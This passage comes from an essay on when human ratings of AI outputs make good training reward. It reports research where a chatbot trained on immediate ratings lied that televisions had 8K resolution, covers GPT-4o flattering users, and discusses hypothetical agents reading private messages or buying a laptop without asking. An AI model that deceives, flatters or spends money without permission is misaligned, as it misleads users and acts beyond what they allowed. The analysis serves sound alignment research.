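People change their minds about an experience for very different reasons, some of them good, so a retrospective judgment isn't always just a bad memory of the moments. Supporters of the sum can object that it is, and the students' choice to repeat the longer cold-water trial seems to support them.

One way to tell is to show the person the full record and see whether they still make the same judgment. The preference for more pain almost vanished when people compared discomfort profiles side by side. But the preference for a rising life remains even though Velleman's readers see both lives in full from the start and don't have to remember anything.

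Suppose a user asks an assistant six questions about tax, rates the first five replies 8 and the last one 3, and gives the whole conversation a 4. A researcher then shows the user the transcript and the six ratings. If the last reply was merely curt, the user may say they'd forgotten how useful the others were and raise the 4 to a 7. In that case, forgetting the earlier replies, or at least neglecting them, had lowered the score by three points. If the last reply revealed that all the earlier ones had used last year's tax rates, the user will leave the score at 4 or lower it, as in the museum conversation.

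A developer with the resources for this procedure should use the corrected verdict, because it removes lapses of memory but keeps the rater's reassessment. The procedure doubles the work of rating, though, and raters can still stick to a hasty verdict out of pride. A transcript full of confident false claims is also as misleading on a second reading as on the first.

### A finished output is also a beginning

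If a retrospective judgment deserves priority because the judge has seen more, then a judgment made a month later, after the user has sent the letter, taken the advice or bought the television, deserves priority over one made when the output ends. From that later point, the finished output is the first part of a longer sequence, and the rating given at its end is a momentary judgment. That rating is a forecast of how things will turn out, and the system that wrote the output can influence the forecast.

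Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a setting in which this influence does damage. A chatbot advises a shopper choosing between three products. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper then buys something or leaves without buying. If the shopper rates the conversation at that point, the chatbot can earn a high rating either by helping them buy well or by convincing them that they have.

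In training, a language model played the shopper and supplied the ratings. The researchers scored the purchases separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the purchase score fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed, when none did.

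Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. For example, the judge learns whether the television has 8K resolution. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, with half using each. Participants rated the conversation right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the conversation again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

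| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings. For the chatbot trained on those ratings, the ratings had no detectable relationship with the value of the purchase (p = 0.47). Its users lowered their ratings by more than a point after learning the outcome, so they had systematically expected too much. Being asked twice can't explain the drop, because ratings of the other chatbot hardly changed.

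This is unusually direct evidence, since the same people judged the same conversation before and after. But nobody spent their own money, the chatbot's replies were written in advance, and the researchers designed the shop so that customers couldn't check what they heard. The study shows that end-of-conversation ratings can fail badly under those conditions, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

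One episode suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that led it to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

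OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. The usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings and later called that the wrong decision.

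A thumbs-up is a retrospective judgment of one reply, but only a momentary judgment of the months a person spends with an assistant. The episode therefore fits the argument well, but it doesn't prove it. OpenAI made several changes in the same update, describes its diagnosis as an early assessment, and published no figures on whether the people who had liked the replies later changed their minds.

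### When users regret it, and when they don't

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, came closer to such figures in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of what they call disempowerment. They used language models to look for conversations in which the Claude assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. They then checked how users had rated such conversations in a sample of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

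Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these got more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users had visibly acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". But approval was above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it, and most of those users kept believing it.

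The comparison is between different conversations, and nobody rated the same one twice, so it doesn't show that people liked a conversation at first and regretted it later. Anthropic does describe a gap between how users see these exchanges in the moment and afterwards. Approval is also low partly because the researchers used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify harmful actions. People who regretted a message but never came back to say so don't appear in the data.

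The false beliefs are the more important finding for a developer who hopes to get better judgments by waiting. A later judgment corrects an earlier one only if the user learns something in between. A shopper finds out that the television isn't 8K when it arrives, but a user convinced by a chatbot that their colleagues are spying on them may never see such clear evidence against it, and may still sincerely approve of the chatbot months later.

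Waiting also has more ordinary drawbacks. A developer can't use satisfaction measured months from now to adjust training this week. Unrelated events also affect later ratings. If a month of such events doubles the standard deviation of the ratings, detecting the same difference between two groups takes four times as many people. And a system that talks to someone every day has more time to influence their later judgment, which is one reason schemes like MONA leave later results out of the reward.

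Simulated hindsight avoids the delay and keeps the chatbot's persuasion from influencing the outcome. It works when someone can say in advance what the relevant outcome is and simulate it reasonably well. This is easy when the question is whether a television has 8K resolution, but not when it is whether a user should have left her husband. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated chains of consequences will need a more elaborate approach.

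### Steps that no result can excuse

People can object to what someone did while admitting that it turned out well. If an assistant reads a user's private messages to find a restaurant booking, the user may be angry about it even if they get to dinner on time.

The broader case for judging steps in their own right is that some steps are unacceptable whatever they achieve. Whether a step is unacceptable in this way depends on what the system knew and had permission to do at the time, so the judge doesn't need to see the ending. If good results can make up for such a step, training will teach the system to take it whenever the results are good enough. A developer who accepts this argument should reward results only in runs that contain no forbidden step.

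Many step labels don't rest on this argument. An annotator who marks down a wrong turn in a calculation is usually worried that it will lead to a wrong answer. It helps to ask raters whether they would still object if they knew that everything would end well. The final result should overrule an objection they would drop, because that objection was a forecast, but it has no bearing on one they would keep. Fan and colleagues' annotators kept their objections to broken rules, which they marked as wrong even in successful runs.

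The GPT-4o episode supports this case as well as the case for waiting. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A judge applying it could have marked down a flattering reply without waiting to see whether the user came to regret it. The expert testers who felt uneasy were right, though they knew no more about the consequences than the users who pressed thumbs-up.

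Someone who thinks that only consequences matter will reject the first premise, because a lie can save a life. They can still oppose training a system to lie whenever it expects a good result, because reward shapes a disposition that the system will apply in millions of conversations, most of which nobody checks.

A list of forbidden steps is harder to write than to defend in principle, because whether an act is wrong can depend on the setting. A chatbot that tells you exactly what to say in a quarrel with your sister is probably overstepping. But if you are in immediate danger, you may need clear orders, and Sharma and colleagues agree that safety should then take precedence over autonomy. Whoever judges a step therefore has to know everything that came before it.

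Setting the reward of a run with a forbidden step to zero may not be enough either. Suppose the honest route to a goal succeeds half the time and earns 1 when it does. A forbidden route always succeeds, but raters catch it 30 per cent of the time. The honest route earns 0.5 on average and the forbidden one 0.7. If a caught violation earns −1 instead of 0, the forbidden route's average falls to 0.4, below the honest route's. The penalty has to be larger when raters miss more violations.

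### Four outputs, four judges

The table describes four invented outputs and how people might judge each of them.

| Output | While it unfolds | When it ends | Later | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour with a companion chatbot every night | The user enjoys nearly every reply | The user is glad of the company | After three months, the user misses friends they stopped seeing | In one reply, the chatbot said it would be hurt if the user went out |
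| A proof | A clever idea in the middle excites the reader | The reader accepts the proof | A colleague notices that line 9 assumes the theorem itself | Line 9 is invalid |
| A news summary of a court ruling | The opening announces that a court has struck down a law | The summary is accurate, because the last sentence says the law stays in force during an appeal | The appeal succeeds and the law survives | Every sentence is true |
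| An agent's comparison of laptops under £800 | The agent makes quick, sensible progress | The agent has bought a good laptop for £760 | A month later, the user loves it | The agent bought it without asking |

In-the-moment ratings suit a **companion chat** well, since people talk to a companion largely for the experience of it. They are a good guide if the chat doesn't affect the rest of the user's day. But suppose it makes one hour 3 points better and each of the other 15 waking hours 0.3 points worse. The day's total falls by 1.5 points, so even someone who judges a day strictly by adding up its moments shouldn't rely on ratings collected during the chat.

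The later judgment may not settle the question, because a user who has come to prefer the chatbot to other people may report no regret. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that duration neglect helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction, because they remember short, intense pleasures and overlook the long, mild misery around them. Asking people how they feel at random times of day would avoid relying on that memory. But a user who values friendship for its own sake rejects the first premise and wouldn't accept any total of pleasant and unpleasant hours as the right measure. The reply about being hurt can be judged without this analysis, because making a lonely person feel guilty for going out is objectionable even if they stay in and have a lovely evening.

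For **the proof**, the reader's excitement is irrelevant, because nobody thinks a proof is good in proportion to how it feels to read. The colleague's later judgment is the right one because the colleague read more carefully, not because it came later. Line 9 was already invalid when the model wrote it. Validity depends only on relations between the lines, which are fixed when the proof ends, so a developer can pay for careful checking without waiting.

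In the private-messages case, the step labels matter because the result can't excuse the offence. Here they matter because line 9 is a part of the proof in Moore's sense, so without it there is no proof. A failed attempt in the model's rough notes is only a means, so it shouldn't lower the score of a valid proof at all.

**The news summary** turns on whether people finish it. The retrospective judge approves because the last sentence corrects the impression that the opening gives. Readers who stop after the opening never see the correction, and for them the partial output is the whole output. A developer could allow for this by weighting judgments by where readers stop:

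$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \, w_t$$

$p_t$ is the share of readers who stop after sentence $t$, and $w_t$ is how an informed judge would rate the first $t$ sentences if they were all that someone read. Suppose half of readers stop after the first sentence and the rest finish. The striking version might get 3 for its first sentence alone and 8 as a whole, for a weighted score of 5.5. A more cautious version that puts the appeal in the first sentence might get 7 both times, for a weighted score of 7. A retrospective judge would still prefer the striking version, because it rates higher as a whole.

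The rater has to be informed because readers who stop early can't tell that they have been misled and would probably rate the striking opening higher. The fact that the appeal later succeeded shouldn't count against either version. Both reported what the court had decided that day, and punishing a summary because of events that hadn't happened yet would teach a model to hedge or guess.

In **the agent's purchase**, only the person who checks the steps is unhappy. The user asked for a comparison, but the agent spent £760 of their money on a laptop. If the reward depended only on how happy the user was a month later, the agent would learn to buy without asking whenever it expected the user to approve, and some users would receive something they couldn't afford. The deciding premise is that spending someone's money requires their permission, whatever they think of the laptop.

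If the user had said "buy the best one under £800", that objection would not apply, and the later judgment would be the one to use. As the shopping experiment illustrates, a buyer who has just finished talking to the agent knows only what the agent has said. The end of the return period would be a sensible time to ask, because the user will have used the laptop for a few weeks and can still send it back.
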